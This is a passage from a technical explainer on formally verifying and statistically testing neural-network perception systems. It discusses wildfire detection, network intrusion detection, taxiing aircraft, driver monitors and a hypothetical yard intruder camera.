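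Certified training doesn't eliminate timeouts either. In 60,000 checks across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Nearly half of these timeouts occurred on one network, where they affected 14% of the photos.

Logic gate networks are a more radical change. Each unit is a gate that turns two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, using an operation such as "and" or "exactly one of the two". Training chooses one of the 16 possible operations for each gate, while the connections between gates are random and fixed. The finished network contains no weights or ReLUs, so an engineer can give it directly to a solver for yes-or-no logic, without rounding errors.

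Suppose software in the yard first checks whether motion is above 0.4 and whether warmth is above 0.3, and a single "and" gate reports an intruder when both are. Motion is never above 0.4 on calm nights, and warmth is never above 0.3 on windy nights, so a one-line proof shows that the gate never reports an intruder in either region. But the gate would miss the crouching person, whose motion was only 0.2.

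Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The networks used tables of personal data, with 7 to 16 facts about each person, to predict things such as income bracket or credit risk. One fairness property requires a network to give the same answer for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, if it is sufficiently confident about one of them. This property covers every possible pair of people, while those in the photo tasks covered only small changes to recorded examples.

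The researchers repeatedly halved the range of confidence levels to find the lowest at which the property held, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for all the networks except most of those with more than 100 gates per layer on the German credit data, which had the most facts per person. In two examples they examined more closely, one with 300 gates per layer and one with 50, every check took less than ten seconds.

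Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks in earlier studies, though some design choices that improved it also slowed the proofs. On one income task, the largest networks with a fixed final layer of 150 gates were 82.6% accurate. Enlarging the final layer to 300 gates raised accuracy to 83.4% but made verification take much longer.

These results are promising for small tables of data, but it is too early to say how well the method would work for cameras, because Kresse and colleagues leave complex images for future work. They also give no direct speed comparison with ordinary networks, because they could not reproduce the times reported in the most similar earlier study.

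Some of their other proofs were empty. In a test of whether similar people get the same answer, the lowest safe confidence level for one income dataset was sometimes higher than any input could reach, so the property held only because it applied to no inputs. Kresse and colleagues caught this by checking whether any input reached the required confidence. An engineer using a specification network could rule out the same problem by using the solver to find at least one picture that that network labels "nobody".

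## Two applied checks: wildfire detection and network intrusion detection

Most of the competition's image tasks check that a network's answer stays the same when a recorded picture changes very slightly. Elbit Systems, an Israeli defense company, found that potential customers for its airborne wildfire detector had little interest in such proofs. *veriFIRE: Verifying an Industrial, Learning-Based Wildfire Detection System* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what customers want instead, which is proof that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. Elbit and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem are working on proofs of this kind in a joint project called veriFIRE. Refaeli and colleagues published results in June 2026.

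### A fire that grows stronger

The detector uses two neural networks to process images from infrared sensors on an aircraft or drone. The first network searches the images for suspicious spots and crops a small area around each one. The second network, f, receives each crop as two frames of 25 by 25 pixels, one current and one from a moment earlier. It scores the pair, and the system issues an alert if the score exceeds τ.

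The researchers verified only f, which has 92,481 adjustable numbers. If the first network misses a fire, f never receives a crop of it, so no proof about f can rule out such an error.

The fires in question are new and far away. Each is smaller than a pixel and only slightly stronger than the clutter and noise around it. For training, a simulator adds artificial fire signals to recordings from real flights without fires, and the researchers write their properties the same way. They take a recorded background with frames b₁ and b₂ and add a fire pattern t to the second frame. If s is the strength of the fire, the first property is:

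*For all s from 1 to 2, f(b₁, b₂ + s·t) ≥ f(b₁, b₂ + t).*

In words, making the fire up to twice as strong never lowers the score below its starting value.

A verifier takes a network and limits on its inputs, so the researchers put an extra layer in front of f. The layer's only input is s, its weights are the fire pattern, and its constants are the background, so its output is the finished crop. The crop contains 1,250 numbers, but the combined network has a single input, so the verifier only has to look for a value of s between 1 and 2 that scores lower than s = 1.

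The yard's original classifier shows how a stronger signal can lower a score. Suppose the empty yard has motion 0 and warmth 0.2, and a person in a very thick coat adds 0.2 to the motion and nothing to the warmth. The extra layer computes m = 0.2s and w = 0.2. At s = 1, both units are zero and so is the score. At s = 2, the person is moving twice as much, but h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score falls to −0.1. A lower score means stronger evidence of a branch in the wind.

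The researchers ran the check on 2,011 pairs of a background and a fire pattern, using the verifier α,β-CROWN:

| Answer | Pairs | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 56.4% | 237 seconds |
| Counterexample | 877 | 43.6% | 212 seconds |

A counterexample is any drop in the score as the fire grows, so the 44% failure rate is not necessarily a rate of missed fires. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the property fails even though both scores may be far above τ. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how many of the 877 scores fell below the threshold, which is probably what a customer would most want to know. Where the property is proved, if f detects the fire at its starting strength, it also detects that fire at every strength up to double.

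Because f has only one input, an engineer could also quickly run it at a thousand strengths and would probably find most of the same failures. The proofs add certainty about the strengths between those tested.

### A fire seen through an imperfect lens

The second property has four inputs, which makes testing on a fine grid much less practical. A sensor's optics spread the energy from a distant fire over neighboring pixels, and small differences in manufacturing mean that two sensors of the same model spread it differently. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that calculates the spread over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. It depends on the fire's position within the central pixel (x and y) and on a blur parameter, σ (sigma). The researchers multiply the result by the fire's intensity, I. For one background b, the property is:

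*For all x and y from −0.5 to 0.5, all σ in the range that manufacturing allows and all I from I₀ to I₁, f(b with the blurred fire added) ≥ τ.*

The lower limit, I₀, is an intensity that f had classified satisfactorily in random tests, and the upper limit comes from the sensor. Elbit keeps the exact ranges of σ and I confidential. (Strictly, the formula should have > in place of ≥, because a score of exactly τ does not trigger an alert.)

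The manufacturer's function contains operations that verifiers can't handle, so the researchers trained a small network, with 18,521 adjustable numbers, to imitate it. This network turns the four inputs into a patch of 25 pixel values, a fixed layer adds the patch to the center of the current frame, and f scores the result. The whole chain is again an ordinary network with limits on its inputs.

A proof about this chain applies to the real sensor only if the imitation is accurate. The researchers found that the imitation's errors on training and validation samples were below the sensor's noise. This is good evidence, but the error could still be larger between samples. The team plans to verify the blur network too. Counterexamples are less of a problem because an engineer can enter the same four numbers into the manufacturer's function and check whether f still misses the fire.

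Each check had a graphics processor and a limit of four hours:

| Answer | Backgrounds | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27.3% | 8,014 seconds |
| Counterexample | 212 | 10.5% | 44 seconds |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 62.2% | stopped at 4 hours |

These 212 counterexamples are more serious than the 877 earlier ones because the score actually falls below τ. On those backgrounds, f misses a fire at least as strong as the one that passed random testing. The researchers now look for background textures and fire patterns that cause such failures and use them to choose new training data.

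The verifier timed out on 1,251 properties. Many of these may well be true but hard to prove, since the verifier usually found counterexamples in under a minute. But nobody has shown this, and some of the properties could have counterexamples that are unusually hard to find.

The paper says the blur experiment had 1,698 checks in one place and 2,011 in another. The results add up to 2,011, so that is probably the right number. The paper also gives an average time of 2,188 seconds over all the checks, which is correct only if every timeout counts as zero seconds. If timeouts count as the four hours they took, the average is about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours.

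### The missing query

Both properties concern real fires, so they correspond to R3, the requirement to act when an intruder is present. A network that gave every crop the same high score would satisfy both properties and, unlike the siren that never sounds, would raise an alert for every suspicious spot.

Elbit handled the "no fire, no alert" requirement by measurement, without a verifier. The team ran the detector on extensive flight recordings without fires, studied the scores, and set τ so that the average false alarm rate met the operational requirement. The encoding could easily have included a background without a fire, since the extra layer outputs the background alone when s is 0, but the range of s starts at 1.

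Checking one such background needs no verifier either, because an engineer can simply run f on it. A proof becomes useful when something can vary, such as the noise in the current frame. If n stands for the noise added to the pixels, a suitable query is:

*For all n in which every value is between −ε and ε, f(b₁, b₂ + n) ≤ τ.*

A proof would show that no noise up to ε can cause a false alarm over this patch of ground, as the sensor recorded it on that flight. It would not cover the next patch or the same patch at noon. It would cover a sun-heated roof or a glint off a pond only if the change to every pixel stayed within ε. We also can't work out from a proof for one background how often the detector raises a false alarm in an hour of flight.

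As with the burglar in dark clothes, a larger ε can bring an input into the region that doesn't belong there. Once ε is as large as the brightest pixel of the faintest fire, the blur property requires an alert for a crop on which the noise property forbids one. Because the fires are only slightly stronger than the noise, this could happen at quite a small ε. The verifier may also time out, because the query lets 625 pixel values vary independently, and it timed out on most backgrounds when only four quantities varied.

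If the query covered every recorded background, it would probably be false. A threshold that permits some false alarms normally leaves a few recordings with scores above it, and the query fails on those even without noise.

### Legitimate traffic as an input region

Computer security researchers have proved something close to "no intruder, no alarm", where an intruder is malicious traffic. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, trained a neural network to label connections between computers as benign or malicious. They mainly aimed to detect denial-of-service attacks, which overload a web server, for example by requesting a page repeatedly.

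The network does not read the contents of a connection. For each of the first ten packets, it receives the size, the direction, the time since the previous packet and the flags, which are markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. It also receives the protocol and the time since the same two computers last connected. Flood and colleagues could therefore describe an ordinary visit to a web page as a set of conditions on these numbers:

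| Part of the connection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Opening | The first three packets have the standard flags and directions, and sizes of 52, 52 and 40 bytes |
| Request | The fourth packet is a request of normal size, and the fifth acknowledges it |
| Time since the last connection | Long enough not to be part of a flood |
| Gaps between packets | Within normal limits, either one by one or in total |
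| Packet sizes | At least 40 bytes each, and more than 400 in total from the fifth packet to the tenth |

The property, which they call GoodHTTP, is:

*For all connections x, if x meets every condition, the network labels x benign.*

If P means that a connection is malicious and D means that the neural network labels it malicious, this is the link "not P implies not D", with the table's conditions in place of "not P". The verifier Marabou proved it for every combination of sizes and gaps within the limits, including ones that don't appear in any recording.

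The proof guarantees that anything meeting the conditions will raise no alert, even if it is harmful. An attacker who hides a malicious command inside one normal-looking request would also go undetected, because the network never reads the request.

The region is also small. In the test data for denial-of-service attacks, only 4,696 of 211,174 benign connections (2.2%) fell inside the benign specification, compared with 7.1% in the training data. Flood and colleagues consider this encouraging because they meant to describe only certain kinds of benign traffic. That is reasonable, but nearly 98% of the benign test connections have no guarantee against a false alarm.

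The verified rules for malicious traffic had far better coverage, applying to 82.8% of the attacks in the same test data. One of these rules labels a connection malicious if its opening or its request is malformed. Read literally, the rule also applies to harmless connections that aren't web traffic, such as remote logins, so it suits only a detector that monitors nothing but web traffic.

Another rule, for floods of well-formed requests, almost certainly contains a misprint. The text describes such floods as attacks, but the formula ends in "benign". The same line appears in Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025). An engineer who copied the formula would be requiring the detector to treat these attacks as benign.

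Writing the conditions took many rounds, more than 40 for some specifications. A first draft would fail because the verifier found an impossible counterexample, such as a connection with a negative duration. A person then checked the counterexample and added a condition to exclude it. Adding conditions this way is safer than weakening a property until it passes, as long as the person excludes only impossible connections.

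The researchers also had to limit the number of cases. If each of ten packets can travel in either direction, the verifier has to check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. They kept four common patterns of directions, which reduced the number of checks to 16 but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data.

### Retraining on counterexamples

In a preliminary experiment with port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open connections, ordinary training was not enough: Flood and colleagues could verify none of their properties until they retrained the network. They searched each region for inputs that the network labeled wrongly, added these to the training data with the correct labels, and trained again. The search follows the network's gradients, so it is fast but can miss counterexamples, and the verifier then checks whether any remain.

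Retraining also greatly improved results on data from other sources. All the networks learned from a public dataset recorded in 2017. The researchers tested them on a 2018 dataset and on the researchers' own generated attacks, with different connection speeds and page sizes. The scores are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right.

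| Attack | Test data | Ordinary training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 2018 dataset | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service | Generated | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Password guessing, remote login (SSH) | 2018 dataset | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Password guessing, file transfer (FTP) | Generated | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Half the test connections were attacks, so a detector that labelled every connection an attack would score 0.67. The ordinary network scored lower than that, as did LUCID, a more complex detector designed for denial-of-service attacks, which scored 0.54 and 0.55. The password-guessing results are more surprising, since neither network had been trained on such attacks. Flood and colleagues explain that guessing passwords, like flooding a server, involves many connections in quick succession, and the retrained network had learned to detect this pattern.

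The improvement seems to come from the information about web traffic and attacks in the conditions, rather than from robust training in general. The researchers trained another network to keep its answer under small changes to each recorded connection, and verified that it did, but it scored only 0.58 on the test data. The proof does not itself improve the network, but it confirms that the network trained on these conditions learned them everywhere in the region.

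According to Flood, retraining lowered the score on the training data from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96, though he argues that the original figure mostly reflected memorization of a repetitive dataset. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, found a similar trade-off with handwritten digits. They trained a network to keep its outputs nearly constant when the image changed. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0%, while the share of deliberate attacks that failed to break the property rose from 0.5% to 92.4%.

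The network with the verified traffic rules is small, with about 44,000 parameters, and the verifier proved GoodHTTP for it in 41 seconds. The researchers proved the same property for seven larger networks. The largest had 2.8 million parameters, 65 times as many, and its proof took about five and a half hours, 480 times as long.

### Features with meanings

A traffic specialist can write down what a normal web connection looks like because every number the network reads has a meaning. The fourth number might be a packet's size in bytes, which the protocol limits. The same is true of the distances and speeds in the aircraft networks. Flinkow and colleagues observe that sensor readings, "unlike pixels in images, have well-defined mathematical or physical meaning." The 300th pixel of an infrared crop might show grass on one flight and a road on the next, so knowing that there is no fire doesn't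 usefully limit its value.

The difference also affects whether an engineer can rule out unrealistic counterexamples. To exclude connections with a negative duration, the engineer adds the condition "duration is at least zero". No one can write a similar condition on pixels that excludes every crop that looks like static and keeps the real ones.

Knowing what the inputs mean also lets engineers state what an attacker can do. In a separate experiment, Flood and colleagues assumed that an attacker can delay packets, pad them or switch on harmless flags, but can't change the server's replies. They had the verifier search for attacks within these limits that the network would label benign. Delaying packets worked best by far, and changing only the flags never worked. However, numbers that satisfy every condition may not match any real sequence of packets. *Generating traffic-level adversarial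 examples from feature-level specifications* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns the verifier's counterexamples back into traffic, so that engineers can replay them against a complete detection system.

The veriFIRE team avoided the problem with pixels by varying only meaningful quantities, such as the fire's strength and position. This works for a fire because a distant fire is little more than a bright dot, and the sensor's manufacturer can calculate how the dot spreads across the image. It doesn't work for scenes without a fire, which include every landscape the aircraft might fly over.

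The word "nobody" poses the same difficulty for the yard's camera, and an intruder is harder to imitate than a fire. The owner could paste pictures of people into recordings of the empty yard and vary their size, position and brightness, which would give a verifier a limited version of R3 to check. But people also crouch, carry ladders and wear hoods, and no manufacturer supplies a function that models these variations.

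## Measuring how often the system acts wrongly

Nobody can prove R2 for every picture of an empty yard without first describing which pictures those are. An engineer can still restate it as a limit on a probability:

*When no intruder is present, the probability of an action is at most q.*

The limit q needs a unit, such as one decision, one night or one camera-year (one camera running for a year). To check the limit, the engineer runs the whole system at times when someone knows the yard is empty, and counts the actions. This tests the sensors, the classifier and the decision rule together, without needing a substitute for "no intruder". But the count covers only a sample, so the result is an estimate.

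### How many quiet trials are enough

Suppose the system goes through n independent trials in an empty yard and never sounds the siren. If the true false-alarm rate is p per trial, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero false alarms in n trials therefore supports a rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1 in 100 for 300 trials. The 95% means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, at most 5% of such n-trial tests would have no false alarms.

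A test with a few false alarms can still support an upper bound on their rate. One false alarm in n trials supports a bound of about 4.7/n, and two support a bound of about 6.3/n. The engineer must fix the length of the test in advance, because someone who restarts after every false alarm will eventually get a run with none from almost any system.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alarm company runs 100 cameras like the yard's, each making one decision a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 decisions. Each camera makes 86,400 decisions a day, so it raises 0.86 false alarms a day, and the 100 cameras together raise about 31,500 a year. If there is one real intrusion a year across all the yards and the system catches 90% of intrusions, only about one alarm in 35,000 is real. Catching every intrusion would raise that only to about one in 31,500. The share is low because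 intrusions are rare, or, in statistical terms, have a low base rate.

The company might instead aim for at most one false alarm per camera-year, or about one in 31.5 million decisions. By the 3/n rule, it would need about three camera-years without a false alarm to show this. It can collect that data from three cameras in a year or 36 cameras in a month, although a month in summer provides no information about snow.

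A system that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test:

| True false alarms per camera-year | Chance of three quiet camera-years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 74% |

Even if each camera averaged one false alarm a year, the 100 cameras would raise 100 a year, and about one alarm in 112 would be real.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania ran into the same problem when it tested Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The hoped-for accuracy was 95%, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". CurvePoint, which makes the system, blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school was a test site,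 not an operational deployment.

Even 95% would not have been enough. If 5% of harmless students set off an alert, a hypothetical school with 2,000 students would get 100 false alerts every morning. Low base rates probably also partly explain why fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts to the Baltimore County schools required notifying the police.

### Why consecutive frames are not independent trials

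Three camera-years contain about 95 million decisions, but the company can't replace them with 95 million frames from a few busy weeks. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and two frames taken a second apart show almost the same scene, so if the first causes no false alarm, the second probably won't either.

Suppose an engineer records an empty yard for one calm hour and gets 3,600 frames with no false alarm. If the frames were independent, they would support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,200 per frame. But if the scene never changes, the hour counts as a single trial and supports only a rate below 95%, a bound too weak to be useful.

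Counting longer stretches, such as whole nights, is safer. After 300 nights without a false alarm, the engineer can support a rate below about one false-alarm night in 100, however similar the frames within each night are. Even nights can be related, since one storm may last three nights. The test should therefore cover many separate storms, and the engineer should count the 40 false alarms from one storm as a single event when estimating how often such events occur.

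### An official test for false activations

The US standard for automatic emergency braking checks for unneeded braking in specific test situations instead of measuring how often it happens. Under the final rule, which the Department of Transportation issued in 2024, a car drives over a steel trench plate in one test and between two parked cars in another. In both tests, the system must not increase the car's deceleration by 0.25 g or more beyond what the driver's own braking would produce, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

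This is R2 for two chosen situations, with a definition of "action" that ignores very light braking. A clear limit like this is easy to enforce, and testing it does not take years. But it gives little information about how often a car brakes unnecessarily. If a car passed 30 independent runs over the plate, the 3/n rule would support a false-activation rate below about 10% per plate crossed. The runs would provide no direct evidence about shadows, road signs or plastic bags.

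### How error rates combine with the rule

The yard's siren starts only after two detections in a row. If the classifier wrongly detects someone in 0.001 of empty-yard readings and the errors are independent, the probability of two in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. But whatever caused the first error, such as a warm wall with a moving shadow, may still be there at the next reading, a minute later. If half of all false detections repeat at the next reading, the probability is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, 500 times higher.

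| | Errors independent | Half of errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| False detections per year, at one reading a minute | 526 | 526 |
| Probability of two in a row | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| False pairs per year | 0.5 | 263 |

The classifier's error rate is the same in both columns, so an engineer also has to measure how often one error follows another to tell which column applies.

The rule also makes misses more likely. If the classifier detects an intruder in 90% of readings and its misses are independent, it detects him in the first two readings with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If he stays for a third reading, the chance of two detections in a row rises to 0.89. But if the classifier mostly misses particular people, such as anyone in a thick coat, the third reading helps much less.

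### From an error table to a Markov chain

For a more complicated rule, engineers can combine the error rates in a Markov chain, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other one. The next state depends only on the current state. For the empty yard, three states are enough to find the chance of a false siren during one night:

| Current state | Next: quiet | Next: one detection | Next: siren |
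|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, errors independent | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| One detection, errors independent | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Quiet, half of errors repeat | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| One detection, half of errors repeat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second version, new errors start half as often, which keeps the overall rate of false detections at 0.001. A program called a probabilistic model checker starts with all the probability in "quiet" and redistributes it at each reading. After 600 readings, or ten hours, the probability in "siren" is the chance that the siren has sounded falsely during the night. This chance is 0.06% if errors are independent and 14%, or about one night in seven, if half of them repeat.

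*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. Engineers first run the classifier on labelled data and record how often it gives each answer for each true state in a table called a confusion matrix. They divide each count by the total for its true state to get a probability, and these probabilities replace the camera and classifier in a model of the system. The engineers then add the decision rule and the way the world responds to each action, and a model checker such as PRISM computes the chance of a bad outcome.

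The table stays the same size however large the network is, so the method works for networks far too large for a verifier to check. The method also connects the classifier's accuracy to the system's actions.

The calculation can also convert a limit on the whole system into a limit on the classifier. Suppose the owner accepts one false siren a year. If errors are independent, the classifier can wrongly detect someone in at most about one reading in 725. If half of the errors repeat, the limit is about one in 131,000.

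A single table of average error rates can understate how often errors repeat. Suppose all the yard's false detections occur on windy days, which are one day in ten, and the rate on those days is 0.01. The average is still 0.001. Even if errors are independent within a windy day, the probability of two in a row is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, ten times the value from squaring the average. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building a separate error model for each environment condition.

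### An airplane that turns without needing to

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the airplane's distance from the center line and its angle to it. A controller then steers the airplane straight, left or right. The airplane must stay within eight meters of the center line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

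The researchers sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and built the error tables from 11,108 pictures. This is the table for heading:

| True heading | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 pictures) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

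If the airplane is on the center line and heading straight, the controller should do nothing, so any turn is a false alarm. Multiplying the published probabilities for position and heading gives a 61% chance that the airplane goes straight, which means it turns unnecessarily 39% of the time.

Most of these turns do no harm because the controller can correct them at the next step, but a second wrong turn in the same direction is dangerous. Suppose the network mistakes "straight" for "left", so the controller turns right. The airplane is now to the right of the center line and angled to the right. If the network then places it on the center line and again reports its heading as "left", the controller turns right again and the airplane exceeds the 35-degree limit. The total probability of all such paths within the first two decisions is about 1%. This figure applies to a coarse model in which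 two wrong turns are always enough to break the limit, not to a real airplane.

The researchers also added a run-time check that uses patterns in the network's inner values to recognize pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. When a picture fails the check, the system takes another. About 82% of the pictures passed. On those, the network's accuracy was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on all the pictures. These gains are modest, but breaking the limit takes several errors, so the same two-decision calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.4% instead of 1%. The researchers' longer PRISM calculations also show lower failure probabilities with the check.

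The system aborts if ten pictures in a row fail the check. In the model, the chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes that each picture fails independently, but sun glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so the real chance of an abort could be far higher.

The paper's own table shows that the network confused the two sides in eight of the roughly 7,000 pictures taken to the left or right of the center line, although the paper states that it doesn't make this mistake. The network confused left and right headings far more often, classifying 211 of the 1,972 right-heading pictures as left-heading.

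In the table, the network never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 left-heading pictures, but by the 3/n rule this supports only an error rate below about 1 in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but they left out every error that did not occur in their data, so the intervals may be too narrow. The interval calculation was also slow and could not get past a horizon of four steps within two hours, while PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30.

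The main assumptions Păsăreanu and colleagues state are that the pictures are independent samples and that conditions do not change over time. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other.

### A monitor that decides when to alert a driver

The same kind of model can help engineers choose a decision rule. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for rules that work well despite the classifier's errors. One test involved a driver monitor from the SafeSCAD research project, for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movement, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses any combination of a light, a sound and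 a vibration.

An inattentive driver needs enough alerts to be prepared, but too many alerts annoy an attentive driver. The researchers scored each state and alert for risk and nuisance. They required the expected risk over a 45-minute trip to be at most 100 and the expected nuisance to be at most 6,000. The nuisance limit serves the same purpose as R2, and the risk limit serves the same purpose as R3.

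When the researchers designed controllers as if the network were always right, none of the predicted results met both limits, and the controllers' actual scores differed from the predictions. DeepDECS instead includes the network's error table in the Markov chain. It can also make the controller's response depend on whether an answer passes one or two run-time checks. The confidence check requires the network to give its answer a probability of at least 0.8, after a correction for overconfidence. The robustness check requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly.

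An earlier version of the work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), measures how far the best controllers were from those possible with perfect perception:

| Run-time checks | Average distance from perfect perception |
|---|---|
| None | 300.16 |
| Robustness | 77.85 |
| Confidence | 48.35 |
| Both | 40.78 |

The distance combines risk and nuisance, so it has no natural unit. It probably reflects mostly nuisance, because nuisance is measured on a much larger scale. The first check accounted for most of the effect. Running both checks took about 110 milliseconds on a laptop, far less than the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable.

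A second test, with a robot that must avoid a moving object, shows why the checks help. The researchers ran its collision-predicting network on 49,000 examples:

| Confidence check | Examples | Real collision courses recognized | False warnings on a clear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28,843 | 93% | 5% |
| Failed | 20,157 | 89% | 50% |

When the check fails and the path is clear, the network is no more accurate than random guessing. A controller designed to account for this can treat the two kinds of warning differently.

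This worked example contains an error that engineers should correct if they copy it. The paper defines each probability as a share of all the examples with the same true state, but the calculation divides by only those that also have the same check result. The probabilities for each true state therefore add up to 2 instead of 1. For instance, the network recognized 2,302 collision courses on which the check passed. Dividing by all 5,621 collision courses gives 0.41, but the paper divides by the 2,482 on which the check passed and gets 0.93.

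Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller could ignore it. The proof assumes that the probabilities are exact. In practice, each check splits the test data into smaller groups, so the estimated probabilities become less certain.

All of these guarantees require test data that represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The researchers give the example of an outdoor camera system trained in summer that keeps running after snow has changed the landscape. The driver data came from a simulator, so it is unclear how well the results would apply to real roads.

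### Allowing for uncertainty in the error table

A single estimate for each error rate can make the final answer look more certain than it is. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each estimate with a range in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They tested this on a simulated car that should brake when its camera detects an obstacle ahead, so the errors that matter are missed obstacles.

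The researchers divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each one. All the intervals must be correct at the same time, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final answer. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, for example, each bin needs 99.75%. They then widen each interval because the detection rate changes within a bin as the car gets closer. The model checker uses the full range of each widened interval and returns a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a safe stop.

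The error table came from 181,000 camera readings collected over 500 approaches. In 500 separate test runs, the car crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was probably between 62% and 70%. The full method's range contained the true probability of a safe stop for every bin size tested, while models built from single estimates missed it every time.

This is strong evidence for using ranges, but the individual intervals may still be too narrow. The 181,000 readings amount to about 362 per approach, or roughly nine for every five meters. The interval formula treats those nine readings as independent, although they show the same car from almost the same place. The guarantee also assumes that the widening step fully covers how the detection rate changes within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical study for later.

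### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a limit from recorded errors or scores, without a model of how they arise. The engineer sorts the N recorded values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new value will be at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − α.

For the yard, the owner could record 99 empty nights and note the highest score from each. With α at 0.05, the owner sets τ to the 95th lowest of these scores, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. The next empty night then has at least a 95% probability of passing without a false detection. The owner would need at least 364 recorded nights to limit false detections to one night a year. The wildfire team also set its threshold from recordings without fires, but it aimed for an average false-alarm rate.

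The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 nights the owner might have recorded. An unusually calm set would give a lower τ and more false alarms than promised, and the owner could not tell this from those nights alone.

The method requires exchangeable values, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Readings within one night aren't exchangeable, because each is related to the one before. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround, setting a separate limit for each time step and dividing α among them. With 600 readings a night, each reading would be allowed an error probability of only 1 in 12,000, and the owner would need about 12,000 recorded nights, or 33 years. Using one score per night avoids the problem because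 the nights are then the units. Recent methods for moving systems likewise treat a whole run as one unit.

Geng and colleagues also use the fact that a network's errors depend on the situation; a camera picture may blur at high speed, for example. They divide the possible situations into regions, set a limit on the error in each, and calculate every position the system could reach if its errors stay within those limits. If none of these positions is unsafe, a new run is safe with at least the chosen probability. They tried this on a simulated car that estimates its position from pictures and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor. In both cases, the range of reachable positions was much smaller than with an earlier method whose limits varied only with time.

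Geng and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and the controller stays fixed. The recorded runs must have starting points drawn independently from one distribution, the network's errors must follow one joint distribution, and a new run must come from the same distributions. In the yard example, 99 nights from June and July are not exchangeable with a night in January, so the 95% figure would not apply to the first snowfall.

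## Checking language models that describe a scene and recommend an action

In the systems described so far, a classifier produced a detection and a separate rule turned it into an action. A vision-language model, a large neural network that takes in pictures and a written question and generates a written answer, can do both. It can describe a scene in answer to one question and recommend an action in answer to another. Home cameras already use AI for detection. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's AI-written event descriptions can now mention barking dogs and breaking glass.

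Suppose the yard's owner sends each minute's pictures to such a model and asks "Is there an intruder?" and "Should the siren sound?" D now means that the model answers yes to the first question, and a yes to the second switches on the siren (A). An engineer could previously prove R1 by reading the decision rule, however bad the classifier was. That is no longer possible, because the model computes both answers from the same billions of weights and nothing forces the second to agree with the first.

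Engineers have to rely on testing for these language models because the models are too large for verifiers. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million adjustable numbers. The four models that *VESSI* (2026) tested for surveillance have about 7 billion each, roughly 50 times as many, and other models are far larger.

### The Ring doorbell videos

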